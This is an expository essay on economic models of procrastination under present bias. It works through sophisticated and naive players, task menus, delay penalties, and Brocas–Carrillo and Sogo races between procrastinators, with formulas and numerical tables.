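| v = 20 and c = 10.3 | 0.083 | 11.1 | 8 |

A weaker bias or a larger reward shortens the delay, and a higher cost lengthens it. In the random equilibrium, a higher cost means today's self gains more by leaving the task to a later self. Today's self is then willing to act only if later selves are less likely to do so, and λ* therefore falls.

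When the cost is 4, more patience also lengthens the delay. A player with δ = 0.95 loses little by getting the reward a period later, so today's self acts only if the alternative is a longer wait. But patience also makes the reward worth more to a self that acts now. Differentiating the formula shows that λ* falls as δ rises only while c is below βδ²v, which is 5.67 here. At a cost of 6, close to the upper limit, raising δ from 0.90 to 0.92 raises λ* slightly, from 0.019 to 0.021.

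The effect of patience also depends on whether the reward is a single payment. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's model, completing the task brings a benefit b in every later period, as when someone moves savings to a better account. This stream is worth b/(1 − δ) when it begins, so with δ = 0.9 a benefit of 1 per period is equivalent to v = 10, and all the numbers so far still hold. But if δ rises to 0.95, the same stream is worth 20, and λ* at a cost of 4 rises to 0.408 instead of falling to 0.116 as it does with a single payment. The difference arises because each period of waiting permanently loses one period's benefit from the stream, while a single payment is only postponed.

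The last row of the table keeps βδv − c at 2.3, so acting now is worth as much to today's self as before. The task is worth more from the long-run view, because δv − c rises from 5 to 7.7, yet the average wait triples. Brocas and Carrillo conclude that procrastination is more likely when the activity is important, and that economists can't dismiss self-control as a problem of small decisions. Their conclusion depends on what "important" means. Doubling both c and v leaves λ* at 0.213, because the formula contains them only as the ratio v/c. The wait is longer in the last row because the cost rises from 40 percent of the reward to just over half of it.

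A player can wait a long time and still lose little. With δ = 0.99 and a single payment of 10, the player waits about forty periods on average but loses only 1.67 from the long-run view, out of a possible 5.9. However long the delay lasts, a sophisticate's loss from waiting stays within the earlier limit of c(1 − β)/β, which is 1.71 here. This limit does not hold for every kind of task. *Performance of Procrastinators* (2008), a study of interim deadlines, finds that a sophisticate may take an undesirable action today just to influence what later selves do, and can end up worse off for knowing about the bias.

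### Having more to do

Suppose the player has several identical tasks and can finish at most one per period. Brocas and Carrillo show that the player starts sooner when there are more tasks, because finishing one also brings the others closer. With k tasks left, the player does the next one with probability kλ*, up to a maximum of 1. At a cost of 4, this probability is 0.213 for the last task, 0.426 with two left and 0.852 with four left. With five left, the player acts at once.

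A player who could do any number of tasks in one period would do each with probability 0.213. Being restricted to one task at a time would hurt a time-consistent player, but it leaves the present-biased player's first self no worse off with up to five tasks, because doing the early tasks faster makes up for having to wait for the later ones. Brocas and Carrillo suggest that people who take on more than they can finish at once may be using the workload as a commitment device.

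O'Donoghue and Rabin illustrate a similar conjecture with a person who chooses each day between doing her taxes and playing tennis. The more she likes tennis, the higher the immediate cost of doing her taxes and the longer she puts them off. But if she also has a workbench to paint and other chores to do, a day of tennis delays all of them, and she may do her taxes soon. The other chores make a day's delay more harmful without making the taxes more costly to do.

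### How much naivete it takes

A player who underestimates their future bias only slightly can wait forever instead of three periods. A partial naif expects later selves to behave like sophisticates with bias β̂. O'Donoghue and Rabin assume that the player expects a cycle. If today's self, with its true β, would accept the longest delay in that cycle, every self waits.

A player with a true β of 0.7, a β̂ of 0.75 and a cost of 4 never does the task. The player expects future selves to have a bias of 0.75, and such a self would value acting now at 2.75, a two-period delay at 3.04 and a three-period delay at 2.73. It would accept a delay of two periods but not three, so the player expects one self in every three to act. The player therefore expects waiting today to delay the task by at most three periods. Today's self values a three-period delay at 2.552, which is more than the 2.3 from acting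 now, so it waits, and every later self reasons the same way. At this cost, a player with a β̂ below about 0.747 would expect the same four-period cycle as a sophisticate and act within it.

The threshold differs from task to task. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that, as with Sarver's rising costs, any β̂ above β leads the player to put off some task forever. With β̂ = 0.71, a task costing 1.75 is one of these. Each self values doing it tomorrow at 4.57 and doing it now at 4.55, and believes that tomorrow's self will slightly prefer to do it at once. A sophisticate would finish this task at most one period late and lose at most 0.73 from the long-run view, while the partial naif loses the full 7.25. The same partial naif would finish a task costing 4 within four periods, so a lower-cost task can take longer than a higher-cost one.

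These thresholds depend on the player expecting a cycle. If the player expected later selves to randomise, even the smallest naivete would cause endless delay at a cost of 4. The player would expect later selves to act with a probability that leaves a self with bias β̂ indifferent between acting and waiting. Today's self has a stronger bias, so it would strictly prefer to wait. O'Donoghue and Rabin acknowledge this and exclude such beliefs, partly because they find them unrealistic and partly because the analysis would become trivial. The model therefore shows that a little naivete can be very harmful, but how little depends on which equilibrium is chosen, and the model does not determine that choice.

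Nobody puts off a task forever, and O'Donoghue and Rabin call the endless delay an artifact of their simple model. In practice, outside deadlines end many delays, and some players may eventually learn from their broken plans.

### A better option that stops a player acting

Most of *Choice and Procrastination* concerns a player who must choose both which task to do and when. The player can complete only one task from a menu, and only once. O'Donoghue and Rabin's central observation is that the player picks the task with the largest long-run benefit after costs, but whether they do it today depends mainly on how its immediate cost compares with what they would lose by waiting one more period.

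Adding an attractive option can stop a naif from doing anything. Suppose a naif with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.9 can do a simple job that costs 1 and pays 10. Doing it now is worth 5.3 and doing it tomorrow is worth 5.04, so the naif does it at once. If the naif can also do an ambitious job that costs 6 and pays 20, doing that job now is worth 6.6, which beats the simple job, but doing it tomorrow seems to be worth 7.56. The naif therefore waits, and makes the same choice every day. The simple job no longer gets done either, although it was worth 8 from the long-run view.

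A sophisticate offered the same two jobs would do the ambitious one within two periods. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that adding an option can never cause a sophisticate who would have acted to never act. They also prove that for a player with any degree of naivete, some additional option would have this effect, whatever is already on the menu.

Their main application is retirement saving. A person has $10,000 in a checking account that pays 1 percent and will retire in thirty years. An account paying 6 percent is easy to open, and with some searching the person could find one that pays 6.2 percent. With annual compounding, the money would grow to about $13,500 at 1 percent, $57,400 at 6 percent and $60,800 at 6.2 percent. Nearly all the gain comes from moving to the 6 percent account. But a naif who wants the 6.2 percent account may plan every week to search the following week, and leave the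 money at 1 percent for years.

The example assumes the person moves the money only once. If switching twice costs nothing, the person may well take the 6 percent account today as a stopgap. O'Donoghue and Rabin's preliminary analysis suggests that such quick fixes make a person less likely to do nothing, but also less likely to ever finish the job. For example, someone who has spent half an hour covering a leaking roof with a tarp has much less reason to repair it this week.

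### Why important goals can wait longer

People usually plan to put more effort into a goal when it becomes more important, but they are also more likely to put off tasks that take more effort. O'Donoghue and Rabin illustrate this with a naif whose β is 0.6. One task costs nothing and the other costs 40, and both bring a benefit in every later period.

| Situation | δ | Benefit of the free task | Benefit of the costly task | What the naif does |
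|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 11 | 20 | Does the free task at once |
| More patience | 0.9 | 11 | 20 | Never acts |
| Benefits doubled | 0.8 | 22 | 40 | Never acts |
| Benefits quadrupled | 0.8 | 44 | 80 | Does the costly task at once |

At the starting point, the free task is the better one, and the naif does it immediately because there is no cost to put off. When δ rises to 0.9, later benefits count for more. Doing the free task now is worth 59.4, doing the costly task now is worth 68, and doing the costly task tomorrow seems to be worth 75.6. The naif therefore keeps postponing the costly task and does neither. Doubling the benefits has the same effect. Doubling them again makes the loss from a day's delay so large that the naif does the costly task immediately.

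Higher stakes can therefore cause procrastination or, as the last row shows, end it. When a naif has only one task to consider, procrastination becomes less likely as patience or the benefit per period rises. With a menu of tasks, the player can instead respond to higher stakes by planning something harder. Brocas and Carrillo's result relies on a different mechanism, which requires the cost to rise relative to the reward but requires neither a menu nor naivete.

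If there is a limit to how much effort is useful, then once the player already plans the most productive task available, raising the benefits further can only help the player start. The worst case is open-ended work, such as a paper that could always be a little better, where each extra hour adds less than the one before. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that if the benefit per unit of effort shrinks toward zero, a sufficiently patient player with any naivete will never start.

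Suppose the benefit per period is the square root of the effort. A naif with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.9 plans to spend 20.25 units of effort tomorrow for a benefit of 4.5 per period. If today's self had to act, it would choose a smaller version requiring about 9.9 units. It values doing the smaller version now at 9.9 and doing the full version tomorrow at 12.8, so it waits. With these options, a naif waits forever whenever δ is greater than β. Multiplying all the benefits by ten doesn't change this, because the planned effort also grows.

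Adding the same amount to the benefit of every task reduces procrastination if the amount is large enough. The player then loses more with each period of delay but gains no reason to plan a harder task. A bonus for finishing a paper, whatever its quality, would therefore reduce procrastination more than a bonus that grows with quality.

### Penalties that rise with delay

An employer could also charge for delay. Suppose a naif faces the task with c = 4 and v = 10, and each period of waiting brings a penalty that the naif pays one period later. Without the penalty, the naif values waiting at 3.15 and acting now at 2.3, a difference of 0.85. Today's self gives the penalty a weight of 0.63, so the naif acts at once if the penalty is above about 0.85/0.63 = 1.35. If a period of delay costs the employer 1 and the employer passes on that amount, the naif still waits. A time-consistent player acts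 at once without a penalty.

When the cost of the task is fixed, the employer can prevent delay by setting a high enough penalty. When the cost varies from day today, it is sometimes right to wait for a better day, and a harsh penalty would force the worker to act on a bad one. *Incentives for Procrastinators* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) studies this problem. If the employer knows how likely each cost is, some scheme always gets the worker to act when it is efficient. If only the worker knows, the employer can still achieve this with time-consistent workers, but often not with procrastinators, because a penalty strong enough to overcome their bias may be too strong for the costs they face. The best scheme for procrastinators typically punishes delay more heavily as time passes, so that a worker who has a few bad days at the start can wait for a better one but is discouraged from putting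 the task off for weeks.

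## A race between players who foresee their own delay

Brocas and Carrillo turn this task into a race by adding a second sophisticate with the same preferences. Each player has a separate task, with the same cost c and reward v, and receives v only if the rival has not finished in an earlier period. If both finish in the same period, each receives the full v. The derivation below follows their 1999 working paper. The journal version, *Rush and Procrastination under Hyperbolic Discounting and Interdependent Activities* (2001), makes a stronger claim about the players' welfare.

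Players who tie each receive the full reward, so finishing before the rival brings no advantage, but a player who finishes after the rival gets nothing. Sogo (2019), in *Competition among procrastinators*, points out that such a race is harmless to anyone who doesn't procrastinate, because every player can secure the full reward by acting in the first period.

### How a rival changes the value of waiting

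Suppose the rival acts with probability p in each period, and each of the player's own later selves acts with probability q. Acting today is still worth βδv − c, because a tie pays in full. Waiting is worth something only if the rival also waits today, which happens with probability 1 − p. The player's next self then acts with probability q. If it doesn't, the player still has a chance only if the rival waits again. Today's self is therefore indifferent between acting and waiting if

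βδv − c = βδ(δv − c) × [(1 − p)q + δ(1 − p)²(1 − q)q + δ²(1 − p)³(1 − q)²q + …].

The sum in brackets equals (1 − p)q / [1 − δ(1 − p)(1 − q)]. Solving for q gives

q = f(p) = Π × [1 − δ(1 − p)] / [δ(1 − p)], where Π = (βδv/c − 1) / (1 − β).

With p = 0 there is effectively no rival, so f(0) is the lone player's completion probability λ*. As p rises, so does f(p), because a more active rival makes waiting riskier. Today's self is then willing to wait only if its later selves will act sooner.

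If f(p) reaches 1, the player acts for certain, because waiting is no better than acting even when the next self is sure to act. With β = 0.7, δ = 0.9, v = 10 and a cost of 4, acting is worth 2.3 and waiting at most 3.15 × (1 − p), so the player acts for certain once p is at least 0.27. At a cost of 6, acting is worth 0.3 and waiting up to 1.89 × (1 − p), so p must be at least 0.84.

In a symmetric equilibrium, both players act with the same probability p, which must either satisfy p = f(p) or equal 1. Both players acting immediately is an equilibrium at any cost below 6.3, because waiting is worthless against a rival who is sure to act now.

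### When both players act at once

At a cost of 4, f(p) is greater than p for every p, so the only symmetric equilibrium is for both players to act at once. A lone player would act with probability 0.213 and wait 3.7 periods on average. If the rival acted with that probability, today's self would be willing to wait only if its own later selves acted with probability 0.79. But a rival facing a player that active would act at once, and then the player would too.

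The same reasoning has little effect at a cost of 6. A lone player acts with probability 0.0185. Against a rival who does the same, the player's probability rises to 0.0220. The rival responds with 0.0227, and both players' probabilities settle at 0.0228. Brocas and Carrillo call this probability μ and show that it is always larger than λ*. At this cost, therefore, two outcomes are possible: both players act in the first period, or each acts with probability 0.0228 per period.

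The equation p = f(p) has another solution at 0.81, but Brocas and Carrillo set it aside as unstable. If one player became slightly more likely to act, the other would respond with a larger increase, and so on until both were certain to act. A slight decrease would instead take them down to 0.0228.

The slow equilibrium first appears at the cost where the curve f(p) just touches the line q = p. That cutoff is

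c* = βδ²v / [δ + (1 − β)(1 − √(1 − δ))²],

which is 5.45 here. A lone sophisticate delays at any cost between 1.70 and 6.3, and over about four-fifths of that range the race leaves immediate action as the only symmetric equilibrium.

Above the cutoff, the slow equilibrium can still be much faster than playing alone. The next table also gives the average wait until the first of two players finishes. Even without a race, the first of two players usually finishes sooner than a player alone would, so the comparison has to allow for that.

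| Cost | λ*, alone | μ, in the slow race | Wait for the first finisher, no race | Wait for the first finisher, slow race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 0.054 | 0.146 | 8.5 | 2.7 |
| 5.75 | 0.035 | 0.057 | 13.4 | 8.1 |
| 6 | 0.0185 | 0.0228 | 26.3 | 21.1 |

In the slow equilibrium, competition does the least to speed players up where the delay is longest. A rival who rarely acts poses little threat, so each player can safely delay because the other does too.

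### What moves the cutoff

With more than two players, the derivation is almost the same, with the chance that every rival waits replacing 1 − p. Brocas and Carrillo call this extension trivial, but the number of players makes a difference. The table below changes one thing at a time and also gives βδv, the cost above which today's self would rather never do the task.

| Case | Cutoff c* | Upper limit βδv |
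|---|---|---|
| Two players, β = 0.7, δ = 0.9, v = 10 | 5.45 | 6.30 |
| β = 0.8 | 6.52 | 7.20 |
| v = 12 | 6.54 | 7.56 |
| δ = 0.95 | 5.59 | 6.65 |
| Three players | 5.81 | 6.30 |
| Five players | 6.04 | 6.30 |

At a cost of 6, a weaker bias or a larger reward removes the slow equilibrium. More patience does not remove it, because it raises the upper limit by more than it raises the cutoff, widening the range of costs at which the players may get stuck. Adding players narrows that range. With five players and a cost of 6, everyone acts at once, because at least one of the four rivals is too likely to act today. This assumes that whoever runs the race pays all five in full.

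### Whether the race costs the players anything

Each player's first self has an expected payoff of βδv − c in every symmetric equilibrium of the race and in the lone player's random equilibrium, because in each of them the first self either acts or is indifferent to acting. Brocas and Carrillo conclude that competition makes players finish sooner, on average, without reducing welfare. In the journal abstract, they claim that competition can even increase each player's expected welfare. That claim covers tempting tasks as well as costly ones, but the long-run view supports it for costly tasks too.

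| Cost | Outcome | Value to the first self | Long-run value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Alone, random equilibrium | 2.30 | 3.65 |
| 4 | Race, both act at once | 2.30 | 5.00 |
| 6 | Alone, random equilibrium | 0.30 | 0.476 |
| 6 | Race, slow equilibrium | 0.30 | 0.487 |
| 6 | Race, both act at once | 0.30 | 3.00 |

By the long-run measure, players gain from the race in every case, although the gain is tiny in the slow equilibrium. Today's self values waiting at 0.63 times the chance that the rival waits today, times the long-run value of still having the task tomorrow. At a cost of 6, this product must equal 0.30 with or without a race. The race lowers the chance of still having the task tomorrow, so the long-run value of having it must be slightly higher to compensate.

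At a cost of 6, the two possible outcomes differ greatly in the long-run view, but the players' first selves are indifferent between them. Their selves one period earlier would strongly prefer that both act immediately, because from the day before that race is worth 0.63 × 3 = 1.89 and the slow race only 0.31. Two players who could agree a day in advance would therefore choose to act immediately. Neither would then want to break the agreement, because waiting is worthless if the other player acts.

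The claim that the first self loses nothing also depends on how a lone player would behave. At a cost of 4, that player might follow one of O'Donoghue and Rabin's fixed cycles instead of acting at random. In a cycle that starts with a wait, the first self gets between 2.55 and 3.15, which is more than the 2.30 it gets in the race. By this comparison, the race makes the first self worse off by removing a delay it would have enjoyed. The race is still better on the long-run view, since the longest wait in the cycle reduces the value from 5 to 3.65.

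In most timing games, competition to be first is bad for the players. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) show in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* that when two firms are choosing when to adopt a new technology, the threat of a rival moving first makes the leader's and the follower's profits equal. Thijssen writes of similar models that competition to become the leader may erode the advantage of leading. Firms like these may have good reason to wait, and the race can push them into moving too early. In Brocas and Carrillo's race no date is too early, because a time-consistent player would act in the first period anyway. Fudenberg and Tirole also find that if a firm gains little enough by moving first, both firms can adopt late in equilibrium, which is their best symmetric outcome, whereas for two procrastinators joint delay is the problem the race was meant to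 solve.

### When tied players share the reward

In a footnote, Brocas and Carrillo consider giving each player v/2 in a tie and expect the results to be "essentially the same". This is only partly true for the numbers used here. With shared ties, acting today is worth βδv(1 − p/2) − c, because the rival takes half the reward with probability p. If the rival is sure to act, this equals 3.15 − c, so both players acting at once is no longer an equilibrium at any cost above 3.15.

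In a symmetric equilibrium where each player acts with the same probability p in every period, indifference requires

βδv(1 − p/2) − c = βδ(1 − p)W, where W = p[δv(1 − p/2) − c] / [1 − δ(1 − p)²].

Here W is the long-run value of the race to each player. Solving the equation numerically gives the following results.

| Cost | Situation | Chance of acting per period | Value to the first self | Long-run value |
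|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Alone | 0.213 | 2.30 | 3.65 |
| 4 | Race with shared ties | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.61 |
| 6 | Alone | 0.0185 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| 6 | Race with shared ties | 0.0178 | 0.24 | 0.39 |

At a cost of 4, the race still makes the players much quicker, but they lose more than half of the long-run value they would have alone. At a cost of 6, the race makes each player slightly slower, because the risk of sharing the reward makes today's effort less attractive. The welfare claim therefore depends on giving both players the full reward when they tie.

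Sogo considers a harsher rule that pays only one winner even if several workers finish together. He expects at least one worker to finish in the first period, but thinks many would lose the incentive to try. If a random draw decides a tie between two players, each expects half the reward, as in the calculation above. At a cost of 4, there is then a 16 percent chance that neither acts in the first period.

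The rule for ties also matters when nobody has present bias. Saraf, Karlin and Morgenstern (2020), in *Competition Alleviates Present Bias in Task Completion*, model two players who race by choosing among routes to a finish, where quicker routes cost more. If tied players each receive the full reward, they can settle on any route that isn't plainly worse than another, however slow it is, because neither gains by finishing a step ahead. If tied players split the reward, a player may take a costlier, quicker route to win all of it. The players can then settle on a shared route other than the quickest only if the next quicker one costs more by at least half the reward. Giving tied players the full reward protects their welfare, but it also removes any reason for either to break a joint delay.

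### Agreeing to wait

Below the cutoff, if each player must act with the same probability in every period, the only outcome is that both act immediately. If the players can vary their behavior by date, they can also delay together. At a cost of 4, suppose both expect to wait today and act tomorrow. Waiting is then worth 3.15 to each of today's selves and acting is worth 2.30, so both wait. Tomorrow both act, because each expects the other to. By the same reasoning, they can wait together for up to three periods, which is also the longest wait in the lone player's cycle. At a cost of 6, they can wait for up to eighteen periods.

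Sogo compares the race to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best if both go after a stag, but either can safely catch a hare alone. Acting now corresponds to hunting the hare, since it guarantees a player's reward whatever the rival does. Today's selves prefer that both players wait, which corresponds to hunting the stag, but a player who waits gets nothing if the rival acts. Sogo assumes that coworkers will talk to each other and choose the outcome today's selves prefer, and cites earlier research in which communication helped players coordinate on such outcomes.

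Sogo's model has three periods, and anyone who hasn't done the task before the third must do it then. With a cost of 4, two sophisticates who coordinate as Sogo assumes would both wait until the third period. A lone sophisticate would do the same, so the race would not speed them up. If the two had agreed a day before the race began, they would have chosen the first period.

The race can also weaken when players can watch each other. In an extension of the model, Sogo lets players act at any moment within a period and see immediately when someone else has acted. A player who wants to wait then has no reason to go first, because they can follow a rival within the same period and still receive the full reward. Sogo shows that when everyone prefers finishing next period to finishing now, immediate action is no longer an equilibrium if we exclude strategies that are never better than some alternative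 and sometimes worse. The threat of losing to a rival is stronger when a player cannot learn that the rival has finished until it is too late to tie.

### What the players know about each other

Both players in Brocas and Carrillo's race know that the other is present-biased. If one of them were time-consistent, and the other knew it, the slow equilibrium would disappear. At a cost of 6, a time-consistent rival values acting now at 3 and acting tomorrow at no more than 2.7, and so acts at once. The sophisticate then values acting at 0.30 and waiting at nothing, and so acts too.

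A sophisticate who is at least 84 percent sure that the rival is time-consistent will act at once, even if the rival is another procrastinator. If two sophisticates make this mistake about each other, both finish in the first period and are better off in the long-run view than in the slow equilibrium, where players who judge each other correctly can remain stuck for twenty periods.

Flesch, Méder and colleagues (2025), in *Time inconsistency and second-order beliefs over types in extensive-form games*, develop a general method for analysing two-player games with time-inconsistent players. They find that what naive players believe about the other player's beliefs can change the solution even in fairly simple games. Brocas and Carrillo avoid this complication by assuming that both players are sophisticated and know each other's preferences.

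### Promotions and research

Brocas and Carrillo give two examples of such races: research and development, and competition among employees for a promotion. Economists already regarded competition for promotion as a cheap way for managers to get more effort from their staff. Brocas and Carrillo argue that when employees are present-biased, it also prevents procrastination, and that the employees lose nothing because the race serves as a commitment device for them.

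The rule for ties doesn't fit a single vacancy or a single patent very well. If two employees present equally good ideas in the same week, the firm usually can't give both the same job. The calculation with shared ties is closer to this situation, and there the employees do lose. The original model would better fit a bonus that the manager pays to everyone who finishes in the same week as the first finisher, but to nobody who finishes later.

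The manager also needs to consider whether one completed task is enough. In the slow equilibrium at a cost of 6, about 99 percent of races end with only one of the two tasks done, because the other player then has no reason to continue. Without a race, both tasks would eventually get done. A manager who needs a report from each employee could therefore end up with only one, though a few weeks sooner. Losing the second project matters less in research if both laboratories are looking for the same invention. In that case, Brocas and Carrillo advise regulators to be wary of letting the laboratories cooperate, because a joint project gives each laboratory more reason to delay than separate projects do.

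## A race with players who underestimate their own delay

Brocas and Carrillo's race speeds up players who foresee their own delay. Sogo puts partial naifs, who underestimate their own delay, into the same race with the same third-period deadline and finds that the race can slow them down. The slowdown comes from a mistake that a partial naif can also make without a rival.

### A cheaper task, done later

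The first self would rather act now than one period later if the cost is no more than L(β), the lower limit from the no-deadline case, which is 1.70 with β = 0.7, δ = 0.9 and v = 10. It would rather act now than two periods later if βδv − c ≥ βδ²(δv − c), or equivalently

c ≤ H(β) = (1 − δ²)βδv / (1 − βδ²).

With the same numbers, H(β) is 2.76. At a cost between 1.70 and 2.76, the first self would like to leave the task to the second, but would rather do it now than leave it to the third. Its choice therefore depends on whether it expects the second self to do the task.

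A sophisticate knows that the second self would also want to wait, and so acts in period 1. A partial naif expects the second self to act if the cost is no more than L(β̂), the same limit calculated with β̂ in place of β. For a player with β̂ = 0.75, that limit is 2.08. The next table compares costs above and below it.

| | Cost 2.4 | Cost 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the first self of acting in period 1 | 3.90 | 4.40 |
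| Value to the first self of acting in period 2 | 4.16 | 4.47 |
| Value to the first self of acting in period 3 | 3.74 | 4.03 |
| What the first self expects of the second | To wait | To act |
| What the first self does | Acts | Waits |
| When the task gets done | Period 1 | Period 3 |

At an effort cost of 2.4, the player doesn't expect to act in period 2 and so does the task immediately. At a cost of 1.9, the player puts the task off, expecting to do it in period 2. But in period 2, acting is worth 4.40 and waiting 4.47, so the player waits until the deadline. From the long-run view, the player's payoff is 6.60 at the higher cost and only 5.75 at the lower one. A manager who makes the work slightly easier could therefore get it later and leave the worker worse off.

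The reversal occurs only if the player's naivety is slight. If β̂ is above about 0.816, L(β̂) is higher than H(β), and the player waits until period 3 at any cost above 1.70. Sogo shows that in this three-period problem a player closer to sophistication never finishes later than a more naive one. In Sarver's example, the partial naif finished before the sophisticate, but the cost rose from week to week.

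The reversal also occurs only in a narrow range of costs, which shrinks as δ approaches 1. With δ = 0.99, which is still rather impatient if a period is a week, L(β) is 0.23 and H(β) is 0.44, against a reward of 10. With δ = 1, both are zero. So over three short periods, the reversal is limited to tasks whose costs are very small relative to their reward.

### One optimist in the group

Suppose ten employees each have a true β of 0.7 and a task with a cost of 2.4. Nine believe their β is 0.75 (β̂ = 0.75). The tenth, the optimist, believes it is 0.9 (β̂ = 0.9). Without a race, the nine finish in period 1 and the optimist finishes in period 3.

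Now the manager announces a race under Brocas and Carrillo's rules, in which everyone who ties gets the full reward. If only the nine took part, they would still act in period 1, because each would expect the group to put the task off again in period 2 and none of them wants to wait until period 3.

The optimist changes what the other nine players expect. A player whose β really was 0.9 would value acting in period 2 at 5.70 and waiting at 5.35, and so would act whatever the others did. In Sogo's model, everyone accepts the optimist's forecast, so the other nine conclude that they too will have to act in period 2 or lose the reward. Every first self likes period 2 best, so all ten choose to wait.

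In period 2 the optimist's β turns out to be 0.7. Like everyone else, the optimist now values acting at 3.90 and waiting one more period at 4.16. All ten agree to wait again and finish in period 3.

| For each of the nine | Finishing date | Value to the first self | Long-run value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the race | Period 1 | 3.90 | 6.60 |
| What they expect from the race | Period 2 | 4.16 | 5.94 |
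| What they get from the race | Period 3 | 3.74 | 5.35 |

The nine lose even by the standards of the selves who chose to wait. Brocas and Carrillo could defend their race because it left a sophisticate's first self no worse off than acting alone and at random. That defence fails here because the first self does lose, though only by 0.16. The optimist would have finished in period 3 anyway, so he loses nothing.

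Sogo's general result implies that the group behaves like one player with the highest β and the highest β̂ among its members. A race can therefore make the group act sooner if one member has more self-control than the rest, or later if one member merely expects to have more in the future. If the tenth employee had a true β of 0.8, they would act in period 1 at any cost up to 2.57, and the other nine would have to follow.

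The forecast can lower long-run value even when it is correct. Sogo replaces the optimist with a hypothetical rival who arrives in period 2 and is certain to finish at once. The nine then wait for period 2 and do act in it. Their first selves get the 4.16 they hoped for, but the long-run value still falls from 6.60 to 5.94. With the optimist, the error in the forecast causes the second period of delay.

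Sogo's deadline limits the total delay to two periods. Without a deadline, the same reasoning would repeat every day and apply to much costlier tasks. At a cost of 4, players with β̂ = 0.7 who agreed on when to act would wait at most three periods, as in the previous race. If one of them had a β̂ of 0.9, the whole group would expect that player to act tomorrow, because L(0.9) is 4.26. They would all wait, and do the same the next day. The delay would be endless only if the group never learned from that player's repeated failure to act, which becomes harder to believe as the failures accumulate.

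### Making tomorrow less attractive

The nine players wait because they think the work will get done tomorrow. Sogo therefore suggests making early completion in the future less likely by weakening the competition or raising the cost over time, or even by forbidding work the next day.

Each of these measures works when the cost of acting is 2.4. If nobody may work in period 2, the first selves must choose between a value of 3.90 from acting now and 3.74 from acting in period 3, so all ten act now. Raising the cost in period 2 to 2.9 reduces the value of finishing then to 3.84, which is also less than 3.90.

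Weakening the competition is the least obvious of the three. Suppose the race lasts for period 1 only, so an employee loses the reward if a colleague finishes in period 1 and they do not, but faces no competition after that. The optimist's plans for period 2 then no longer force the other nine to act, so they expect to put the task off in period 2 and therefore do it now. The optimist has to act now as well or get nothing. All ten employees finish in period 1, whereas they would all wait until the deadline if the race continued into period 2.

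### Whether the players would really wait

The longer race also has an equilibrium in which all ten act in period 1, so Sogo's result again depends on the coworkers talking and choosing the outcome that today's selves all prefer. Sogo argues that nobody has a reason to lie about their plans, because anyone can secure the reward by acting immediately.

Waiting is risky, though, and the gain from it is small. A player who acts gets 3.90 for certain. A player who waits gets 4.16 if nobody else acts today and nothing if somebody does, so waiting is worthwhile only if the player is at least 94 percent sure that all the others will wait. If there are nine others who decide independently, the player must be more than 99 percent sure of each one. Sogo points out that the argument holds for any number of players, which is true if each is certain that the others will wait. With even a little doubt,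 a larger group is less likely to delay.

Sogo's version in which players can follow a rival within the same period removes this risk. It fits a task that takes a few minutes, such as submitting a finished form. It fits less well with Sogo's own example of a manager asking workers for prototypes, because a worker who sees a colleague's finished prototype probably can't build one before the period ends.

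Paying only one winner would also break the agreement to wait. Suppose the race has two players, a lottery decides ties, and the cost is again 2.4. If the rival waits today, acting is worth 3.90, while waiting leads to a tie tomorrow that is worth 1.32 today. If the rival acts today, acting is worth 0.75 and waiting is worth nothing. Both players therefore act today, whatever they believe about tomorrow.

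But this rule takes most of the reward away from them. Each player's long-run value is 2.10, compared with 5.35 when both delay until period 3 and receive the full reward. In a group of ten, if two players were sure to act, a third would have no reason to join them, because a one-third chance of the reward is worth 2.10 to today's self, less than the task's cost of 2.40. The manager could then end up with two finished tasks instead of ten.

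### What the players believe about the optimist

Sogo assumes that everyone knows the highest true β in the group and the highest β̂. The nine therefore know that the optimist is no more willing to work today than they are, yet they wrongly expect the optimist's β to be 0.9 tomorrow. They expect their own future β to be lower. For the race to cause delay when the cost is 2.4, they must believe that the optimist's future β will be at least 0.784.

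Sogo mentions in a footnote that a player might instead misjudge only their own future behavior and predict everyone else's correctly, or might misjudge other people by more or less than themselves. Sogo argues that this race needs no further assumption because the players have to coordinate. But the players can coordinate on the wrong date only if they share the optimist's error.

Sarafidis (2004), in *Inter-temporal Price Discrimination with Time Inconsistent Consumers*, proposed two ways of solving games with naive players and showed that they can give different answers, even when every player sees all earlier moves. Akin (2005), in *Time Inconsistency and Learning in Bargaining Games*, explains the difference. In what Sarafidis calls an "equilibrium", each player correctly predicts the rivals' moves, as if everyone had announced a strategy, but a naive player may not understand why the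 rivals chose those moves. In "naive backward induction", a naive player predicts the rivals' moves by putting herself in their place. She assumes that they see her as she sees herself, and their actual moves may surprise her.

The choice of solution matters in Akin's bargaining game, where a naive player and a time-consistent player take turns proposing how to divide a sum. If the naive player makes the first offer, they agree immediately under the first solution and one period later under the second.

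It would matter in Sogo's race too. The next table changes only what the players believe. The cost is still 2.4, and we still assume that players coordinate on the outcome they prefer.

| What the nine expect of the optimist in period 2 | What the optimist expects of the nine today | Result |
|---|---|---|
| To act, as the optimist does | To wait | All ten finish in period 3 |
| To put the task off again | To act | All ten finish in period 1 |
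| To put the task off again | To wait, because they share the optimist's forecast | The nine finish in period 1 and the optimist gets nothing |

The first row is Sogo's result. In the second, which corresponds to Sarafidis's equilibrium, the race works as Brocas and Carrillo intended and even eliminates the optimist's delay. In the third, the optimist makes the mistake that naive backward induction describes, and this harms only the optimist.

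Haan and Hauck (2023), in *Games with possibly naive present-biased players*, give a general method for games in which players make a similar mistake. Each player has one belief about their own future bias and another about the rival's, and assumes that the rival holds the same two beliefs. The player works out the subgame-perfect equilibrium that these beliefs imply and plays their own part in it. If the players' beliefs differ, they can follow different equilibria without realising it, as happens in the third row.

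This method cannot represent a player who knows that a rival is naive. Haan and Hauck give an example in which that knowledge is valuable. Player A, who has β = 1/2, can take 10 now or leave a decision to B, who has the same β. B can then arrange a later payoff of 24 for A and 9 for himself, or leave the decision to his own later self, who will be tempted by an immediate 8 that leaves A with 2. If B understands his own weakness, he takes the 9. If he is naive, he waits, because he expects to hold out for 11 instead of taking the 8. If A knows that B is naive, A takes the 10. If A knows about B's bias but wrongly assumes that B knows about it too, A leaves the decision to B and ends up with 2.

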